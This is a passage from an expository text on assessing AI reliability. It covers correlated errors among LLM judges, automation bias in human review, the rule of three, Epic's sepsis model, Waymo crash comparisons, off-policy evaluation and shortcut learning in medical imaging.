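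Random choice is a low standard of comparison. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so careful people would probably share wrong answers too. The 42% also covers only the questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't show how often both were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If the observed figure is 91%, their similarity is

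(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5,

where 0 is what independent models would score and 1 is complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and so that it takes account of how confident each model was. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to questions with known solutions, without seeing the solutions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the accuracy of the judged model. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. The study shows a correlation but doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores, because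 nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its abilities.

One reason a judge can miss errors, Kim and colleagues explain, is that when it doesn't know the right answer, it will accept a wrong one if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose an AI system recommends two drugs that interact dangerously, and neither it nor the judge recognizes the danger. The judge will approve the prescription. A judge also tends to reject right answers to questions it would have gotten wrong, so it is poorly suited to evaluating a system better than itself.

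#### How many votes a panel is worth

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Statisticians summarise it with the effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, this is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

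The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time in such cases. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Better ways of weighting the votes closed little of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the low accuracy partly reflects hard questions, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

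*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer, stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs of responses for which the better response was known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges who are each 92% accurate.

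Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations between these strong models and weaker ones that anyone can download. Adding five of the weaker models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But judges that make different mistakes improve a panel's accuracy only if they are accurate enough themselves. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong judges alone. It did better on a second set of questions, 71.3% against 68.0%, where the strong models had only a small advantage.

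#### Shared errors or faulty answers?

Some of this apparent agreement in error could come from wrong answer keys, which make every good judge appear to make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one question all 37 chose the same answer, and on six others 36 of them did. The study attributes agreement of this kind to flaws in the test.

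The effect grows as judges improve. If two judges each err on 6% of cases, independently of each other, and 2% of the reference answers are wrong, the judges will appear to err together about 3.5 times as often as chance would predict. Faulty reference answers could therefore explain part of the factor of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues measured, though probably not all of it.

Forecasts can be scored without an answer key, because events determine which were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models, GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, but an answer key is unlikely to explain the difference.

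Tan, whose framework for engineering work appeared in earlier sections, sensibly concludes from the studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues that agreement among models is a signal of correctness, but users have to measure how reliable it is in their own field. For example, a hospital could run two models on 500 cases with trusted answers. If the models agree on 400 and are wrong on 12 of those, an agreed answer has about a 3% chance of being wrong in similar cases. The hospital should count these shared errors directly, not multiply the two models' error rates.

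This requires an oracle for the 500 cases, which was missing in the first place. Sometimes a slow or expensive one exists, such as a biopsy or a month of an engineer's time, and users can apply it to a sample but not to every case. Where no oracle exists, as with the best sepsis dose, nobody can measure how far to trust two models' agreement.

### What a human reviewer adds

A person seems to be a better second judge than another machine if she forms her own view, because she learned in a different way from the AI system and can examine the patient. On Kohli's sentence pairs, human annotators' errors were more independent than the models' errors. But a person who sees the AI's answer first and relies on it tends to be wrong where the AI is wrong.

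Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent it. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, also cited by Tan, people accepted more of an AI system's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. This is a particular concern with language models, which can produce a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation.

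In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists for automation bias by showing them mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was wrong, and the least experienced did worst.

Such experiments show that reviewers miss errors, but review can still help. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews its answers, and she would have made 100 mistakes in the same cases without it. She is strongly biased towards the AI and corrects only 20 of its 50 mistakes. She also overturns 10 correct answers. This leaves 30 + 10 = 40 mistakes, fewer than either would have made alone.

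If she had overturned 30 right answers, there would have been 60 mistakes, more than the AI makes unaided. In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes if

*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

When *e* is 5% and *s* is 40%, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the reviewer spoils less than about 2% of the right answers. If the AI improves until *e* is 1%, that limit falls to 0.4%. A reviewer who was useful last year may therefore make a better system worse, even though her skill hasn't changed. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If she mostly catches dangerous overdoses and her own mistakes cause only short delays, review may be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of mistakes.

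The best-known evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system estimated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest risk, and one read each of the others. Screening with AI support found more cancers and required much less reading. Later results showed that interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which an earlier reading may have missed, were no more common with AI support.

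The results of MASAI and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately used wrong suggestions to see how radiologists respond to them, while MASAI measured how a whole screening programme performed with a good AI system, whose errors were presumably much rarer. A programme can find more cancers overall even if its radiologists are easily misled in the few cases where the AI is wrong. The MASAI researchers could also compare screening with and without AI without relying on anybody's opinion, because biopsies confirm the cancers that screening finds and interval cancers later reveal many of those it missed.

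### Making a review informative

A signature on an AI system's output records that somebody accepted it. Tan points out that this gives the output authority but doesn't establish that it is correct. The same holds when the law requires a human to oversee the system. How much an approval proves depends on how the reviewer treats right and wrong outputs. With the same symbols as before, except that *s* and *f* now refer to the outputs she rejects, the chance that an approved output is wrong is

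*e*(1 − *s*) / [*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong 5% of the time. An attentive reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, so an output she approves has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. A tired reviewer rejects 10% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones, so an output she approves has a 4.6% chance of being wrong, hardly better than with no review. The hospital's records show the same approval in both cases.

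A review is more informative if the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's. The AI's suggestion then can't cause errors in her initial judgement, and a disagreement prompts a closer look at the case and a record of which judgement was right. This takes longer because she has to do the whole task instead of reading an answer. She may also abandon a correct judgement once she sees that the AI disagrees, so the hospital should keep both her first and final answers.

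A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI system's answer can still make the same error if both rely on the same faulty information. If a nurse enters a patient's weight as 80 kg instead of 60 kg, the AI system and the doctor may both calculate a dose that is a third too high. The reviewer therefore needs access to the source data, which here means being able to weigh the patient. The same problem arises if the reviewer reads only a summary written by the AI system, since it may leave out an allergy that the reviewer then has no reason to look for.

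A human reviewer also needs enough time. A pharmacist who has to approve 200 prescriptions in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, she can do 80. The hospital could have her check 80 properly and accept the others unreviewed. Those 80 could be the prescriptions on which two models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal mistakes the models share. A system that declines to answer when it is unsure can also reduce her workload.

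None of these measures shows how well a particular reviewer is doing. To find out, the hospital can plant wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real ones without telling her which they are. If she catches 40 of 50, her detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. To measure how often she rejects good work, the hospital can also include outputs known to be right. The same test works for a language model that acts as a judge.

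Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the mistakes the AI system makes, or the result will be misleading. For example, a pharmacist may catch every tenfold overdose but miss every drug interaction the system failed to mention. Planted errors should also be rare, because a reviewer who finds one every ten minutes is likely to be more alert than someone who sees a real error once a month. If the reviewer misses a planted error, the software must stop it before it reaches a patient.

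Testers can plant only errors that they can identify beforehand. In a sepsis reviewer's work, a hospital can plant a dose above the permitted limit or a drug to which the patient is allergic. It can't plant a litre of fluid where half a litre would have been better, because nobody knows which patients would have done better with half. Her detection rate of 80% would then not measure how well she judges the choice between the two amounts, which is the decision on which the hospital most wanted a second opinion.

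## How much does a record of correct decisions prove?

A record of correct decisions limits how often a system could plausibly fail. Suppose a dosing system has handled 3,000 cases without a mistake. A system that failed in one case in 100 would almost never produce such a record. One that failed in one case in 10,000 would produce it about 74% of the time, so the record can't rule that rate out.

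### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the system fails in any one case, and suppose the cases are independent. The probability of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

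*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000.

The 95% confidence describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the chance that this particular system is good enough. If a company tests 40 systems that each fail once in 1,000 cases on average, about two of them will get through 3,000 cases without a failure. A hospital that sees only those two records will be misled into thinking the systems are safer than they are.

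A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If the developers correct the fault, they have a new system, and strictly speaking the count starts again at zero.

### A billion flight hours

Aviation regulators set a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this limit comes from the requirement that no such failure should be expected during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

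Supporting a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, according to the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years of operation, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't establish such figures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a system that has run for *t* hours without failing. If engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. Suppose that every failure rate λ was equally plausible beforehand. After *t* hours without failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to *e*^(−λ*t*). At each rate, the chance of another *t* hours without failure is also *e*^(−λ*t*), and averaging this chance over the rates,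 weighted by their plausibility, gives *t*/(*t* + *t*) = 1/2. Other grounds for trusting the design can reduce the testing needed, but a failure-free record by itself supports predictions only for a period about as long as the record.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would need about 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

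Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to remove faults as they appear, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, the probability that a program would fail on a given input dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of fault removal. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

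The other shortcut is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. Their individual failure rates can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, described in the previous section, the programs did not fail independently.

The argument is weaker for systems that decide rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could be enough. They set such systems aside, because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second and the testers also need time to judge each answer.

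A power scheduler is one of these slow systems. Suppose an operator will tolerate one faulty schedule in ten years, or one in 3,650 daily schedules. Under the rule of three, the operator needs about 11,000 schedules without a fault. If proposing and checking each one takes two seconds, a computer can get through them all in about six hours. Finding 11,000 suitable days to test is harder. Ten years of history contain only 3,650, many with much the same weather as the day before, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the next ten years.

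### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that testers draw cases at random from real use and can recognise every failure. It also assumes that the system and its environment stay as they were during the test. Tan adds that the bound applies only to independent trials under a fixed acceptance rule.

Breaking any of these assumptions can change the result greatly. Suppose developers tested the dosing system on 3,000 adults, but 5% of the hospital's patients are children and the system gives one child in ten the wrong dose. The true failure rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200, which is five times the calculated limit. If the reviewers notice only half of all wrong doses, the limit doubles to 6/*n*, or one in 500. And if the 3,000 cases are really 100 doses for each of 30 patients, they may provide only as much evidence as 30 independent cases, for which the limit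 is about 10%.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, made a sepsis alarm that estimated each patient's risk of developing the condition. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

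In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where its AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These failures would not have been clear from overall accuracy, since an alarm that never sounded would have been right for 93% of stays.

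Part of the difference arose because Epic had identified sepsis largely from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Conditions also changed when the COVID-19 pandemic began. In its first weeks, the daily number of alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020.

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues reported another problem with the original model. Its AUC at Michigan was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model may therefore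 have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An alarm can still be useful if it makes staff act sooner. In a randomised trial in an Ohio emergency department, patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the Epic alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Driverless cars now have a much longer record in real use. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police.

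On this basis, human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. The difference varies with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
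| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways into each other | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the table doesn't show how many of those 88 involved another driver hitting a Waymo from behind.

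Human drivers would have been expected to have about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo had about three. The result is strong even though three is a small count. Allowing for chance, the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 85% to 99% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to support a separate claim about deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. Even if no Waymo had ever been in a fatal crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/271.3 million, or 11 per billion miles, which is no better than the human rate. Showing a rate of one per billion would take three billion miles without a fatal crash, or more than 14 years for a fleet driving four million miles a week. Even that rate might not satisfy the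 public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that cutting road deaths to a tenth would be nowhere near enough for driverless cars.

#### Is the comparison fair?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record independently in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the crash reports and counted only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

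The IIHS results for individual cities are less consistent. In Phoenix the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, but in San Francisco it was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, it was 4% higher. IIHS also warned that current data collection is too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

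The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a little of the difference in injuries, because airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and they deployed in 95% fewer crashes than airbags in human-driven cars. The newspaper's other caveat, that the IIHS study included no freeway driving, is harder to answer. People have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways.

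Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, Waymo's figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

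Infobae also notes that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. The gap has little effect on the precision of the comparison, which depends almost entirely on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had.

#### Changes to the software

Waymo drove its 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software and hardware. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same general method on the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, so most of the record is more recent. Dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions about each one. The record therefore supports a claim about Waymo's driving over several years, but is only indirect evidence about the version on the road today.

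Crash figures can also miss a recurring fault that has not yet hurt many people. Cars in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing. Waymo said in November 2025 that it had fixed the software in all affected vehicles. A year later, the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

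Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it did so because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The 271.3-million-mile comparison leaves out freeways, where the first fault occurred. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can make unusual cases like these seem less important. A regulator needs to know about both the low crash rate and the faults.

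### Judging a treatment policy from old records

Waymo's cars produced their record by driving, but a hospital may be unwilling to let an untested system treat patients. Researchers instead search past records for patients whose doctors did what the system would have done.

Simply averaging the results of patients whose doctors made the choice the system would have made can be misleading. Suppose a system would give an early vasopressor to all of 1,000 past patients, 600 with mild illness and 400 with severe illness. Doctors did so for 60 of the mild patients, of whom 57 survived, and 200 of the severe patients, of whom 140 survived. Of these 260 patients, 197 (76%) survived. However, severe cases make up 77% of the 260 but only 40% of the 1,000.

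Researchers correct for this by weighting each matching patient by one divided by the probability that doctors would have chosen that treatment. The doctors treated a tenth of the mild patients early, so each of those 60 gets a weight of 10. They treated half of the severe patients early, so each of those 200 gets a weight of 2. The estimated survival rate is

(57 × 10 + 140 × 2) / (60 × 10 + 200 × 2) = 850/1,000 = 85%.

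Large weights make the estimate less reliable, because a few patients then decide the result. The effective sample size measures this. If *w* is each patient's weight, it is

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (60 × 10² + 200 × 2²) ≈ 147.

The 1,000 records are thus worth about as much as 147 patients who had actually received the system's treatment.

The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. If doctors gave early vasopressors to patients who looked grey and confused, but nobody recorded those signs, the weights will be wrong, and more records from the same hospital won't correct them.

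#### The AI Clinician

The number of useful records shrinks much faster when a policy makes a series of decisions. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. They trained it on part of a set of 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on a separate database of 79,073 admissions from other hospitals. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The researchers estimated that its policy would do better on average than the doctors had, and they found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

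The records covered up to 72 hours, or 18 decisions, for each patient. A patient's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the system always recommends a single dose, the weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor gives a different one. Suppose doctors agree with the system on 80% of decisions, independently each time. The probability that they agree on all 18 is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, so a test set of 3,400 patients would contain about 61 with a weight above zero. If they agree on 60% of decisions, the expected number is less than one. Researchers can keep more patients in the calculation by letting the policy vary its doses a little, but they are then evaluating a slightly different policy.

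The patients who remain are also unlikely to be typical. Doctors and the system agree most easily about patients who need little treatment, so the estimate may depend mainly on people who would have survived anyway. The lower mortality among patients with matching doses has a similar weakness, because doctors may depart from the usual doses precisely when a patient is doing badly.

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski himself, warned about these problems in guidelines published in 2019. They urged researchers to ask whether the system had access to all the information the doctors had, and how many patients actually contributed to the estimate. The same year, Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether those treatments made clinical sense, which a good average over a whole database can't establish.

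A prospective trial would avoid the need for weights. Researchers could randomly assign some patients to doctors who see the recommendations, then compare their survival with that of the other patients. No such trial of the AI Clinician appears to have been published. In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues used similar methods on a narrower question, when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock. They found lower mortality among patients whose treatment had matched the learned rule, but this result also came from past records.

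### Letting the system decline

A system that is unreliable overall may still be reliable on the cases where it is confident. It can answer those cases and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose a system for reading scans gives a confidence score with each answer. A hospital runs it on 2,000 scans whose correct diagnoses are known from biopsies, and tries three rules for deciding which of its answers to accept.

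| Accept answers with a confidence of | Accepted (coverage) | Wrong among those accepted | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| any level | 2,000 (100%) | 160 (8%) | 9.1% |
| at least 0.7 | 1,700 (85%) | 68 (4%) | 4.9% |
| at least 0.9 | 1,200 (60%) | 12 (1%) | 1.6% |

If the hospital wants an error rate of at most 2%, it should choose the third rule. The limit in the last column assumes that the hospital chose the rule before looking at the results. Trying three rules and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen rule looks good by chance. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk that the true error rate exceeds the limit by three, which raises the limit for the third rule to 1.8%. Tan describes several published methods, known as risk control, that choose a threshold in a similar way. They keep the error rate below a target with a stated confidence,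 such as 95%, as long as future cases come from the same population and the system doesn't change.

A system can easily achieve a low selective risk by answering almost nothing, so Tan's framework also requires a minimum coverage. Radiologists still have to read the scans that the system declines. In this example, the system would have been wrong on 148 of the 800 scans it declined, or 18.5%. If those scans are also hard for people, the radiologists' error rate will rise even though their skill hasn't changed.

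Conformal prediction gives a range or a set of possible answers instead of declining to answer. Suppose a grid operator has 99 past demand forecasts and sorts their errors by size. The 95th smallest is 400 MW, so the operator plans for tomorrow's forecast plus or minus 400 MW. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when added to the list. It then has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so at most 400 MW, however good or bad the forecasting model is.

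That 95% is an average over days. If heatwaves make up 5% of days and the range fails on every one, it can still be right 95% of the time while failing on the days the operator needs it most. The scan reader's guarantee has the same limitation. Suppose 100 of the 1,200 accepted scans came from an old scanner and the system misread 10 of them, while it misread only 2 of the other 1,100. The overall error rate is still 1%, but it is 10% for patients scanned on the old machine. The hospital can calibrate the system separately for each scanner if it has enough biopsies. With only 100 scans from the old machine, even zero errors would leave an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, so the hospital couldn't yet show that the system meets the 2% target for those patients.

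## Why do correct decisions not show that the design is sound?

Correct decisions don't show that a design is sound, because many designs, including bad ones, would have produced the same decisions. Two designs can agree on every checked case but disagree on others, and a claim that a design is sound also covers cases that nobody has seen.

The number of such designs can be enormous. Suppose a system uses ten yes-or-no facts about a patient to answer one yes-or-no question. The facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If testers check 1,000 combinations and find every answer right, 24 remain untested. A rule could answer each of those either way, so 2²⁴ rules, about 16.8 million, fit the test results. Only one of these rules is right for all 24 untested combinations, and for any one of those combinations, half of the rules are wrong.

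A good record is still useful evidence, since training procedures don't pick rules at random from those 16.8 million. But the rule of three's limit on the failure rate holds only while conditions stay the same.

A design is sound if it gives acceptable outputs throughout its operating domain, apart from failures rare enough to tolerate. (The standard for a checker is stricter, since a sound checker never accepts an output that breaks the specification.) Both sound and unsound designs can produce right and wrong outputs, as these examples of an AI system that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays show.

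| | Sound design | Unsound design |
|---|---|---|
| Right output | The system detects a cloudy patch in the lung and reports pneumonia | The system reports pneumonia because the X-ray came from a portable scanner, and the patient happens to have it |
| Wrong output | The system misses a case of pneumonia too early to show on the X-ray | The system reports pneumonia in a healthy patient because the X-ray came from a portable scanner |

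Checking an output shows whether the decision is correct, but it does not usually show whether the design is sound. If the specification allows no failures, one wrong output proves that the design is unsound. Correct outputs, however many there are, prove that it is sound only if they cover every possible case.

### A model that relies on the scanner

Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Suppose that at one hospital, 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it had their X-rays taken on a portable scanner. A model that ignores the lungs and reports pneumonia for all portable X-rays, and only those, would be correct for 90% of patients in both groups.

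At a second hospital, half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones use the portable scanner. The same model is correct for only 50% of each group, no better than tossing a coin.

Breaking the results down by scanner would reveal the problem, but testing more patients at the first hospital wouldn't, because the model really is 90% accurate there. The table compares this model with one that examines the lungs and is right 90% of the time on either scanner. Half of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

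| Patients at the first hospital | Number | Scanner model right | Lung model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, portable scanner | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Sick, fixed scanner | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The two models have the same overall accuracy, but the scanner model is wrong about all 100 patients who were sick but not scanned with the portable scanner, or healthy but scanned with it. To find this out, a tester needs a record of which scanner the hospital used for each patient and a reason to look at it. If the hospital had used the portable scanner for every sick patient and no healthy ones, there would be no such patients, and a tester could never tell the two models apart from that hospital's accuracy figures.

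### Shortcuts in real medical systems

Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. It relies on something that correlates with the right answer in the available data but may not elsewhere.

An early case is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight.

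Another method in the project learned rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a system that treated them as low-risk and sent them home would have deprived them of that care. Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, because those patients had received intensive care too.

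The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if hospitals treated them aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate model that people could still read. They trained and tested it on 14,199 patients, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the original project hadn't noticed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. Doctors could correct each pattern by editing one part of the model. This is much harder with larger models. A second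 model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 parts, too many for experts to examine carefully.

#### Which hospital took the X-ray?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a shortcut similar to the one in the scanner example. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A neural network trained on X-rays from two of the systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana.

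The researchers had labelled 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia but only 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, because much of its apparent skill had come from telling the two hospitals apart.

To test this explanation, they built several training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, so that the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

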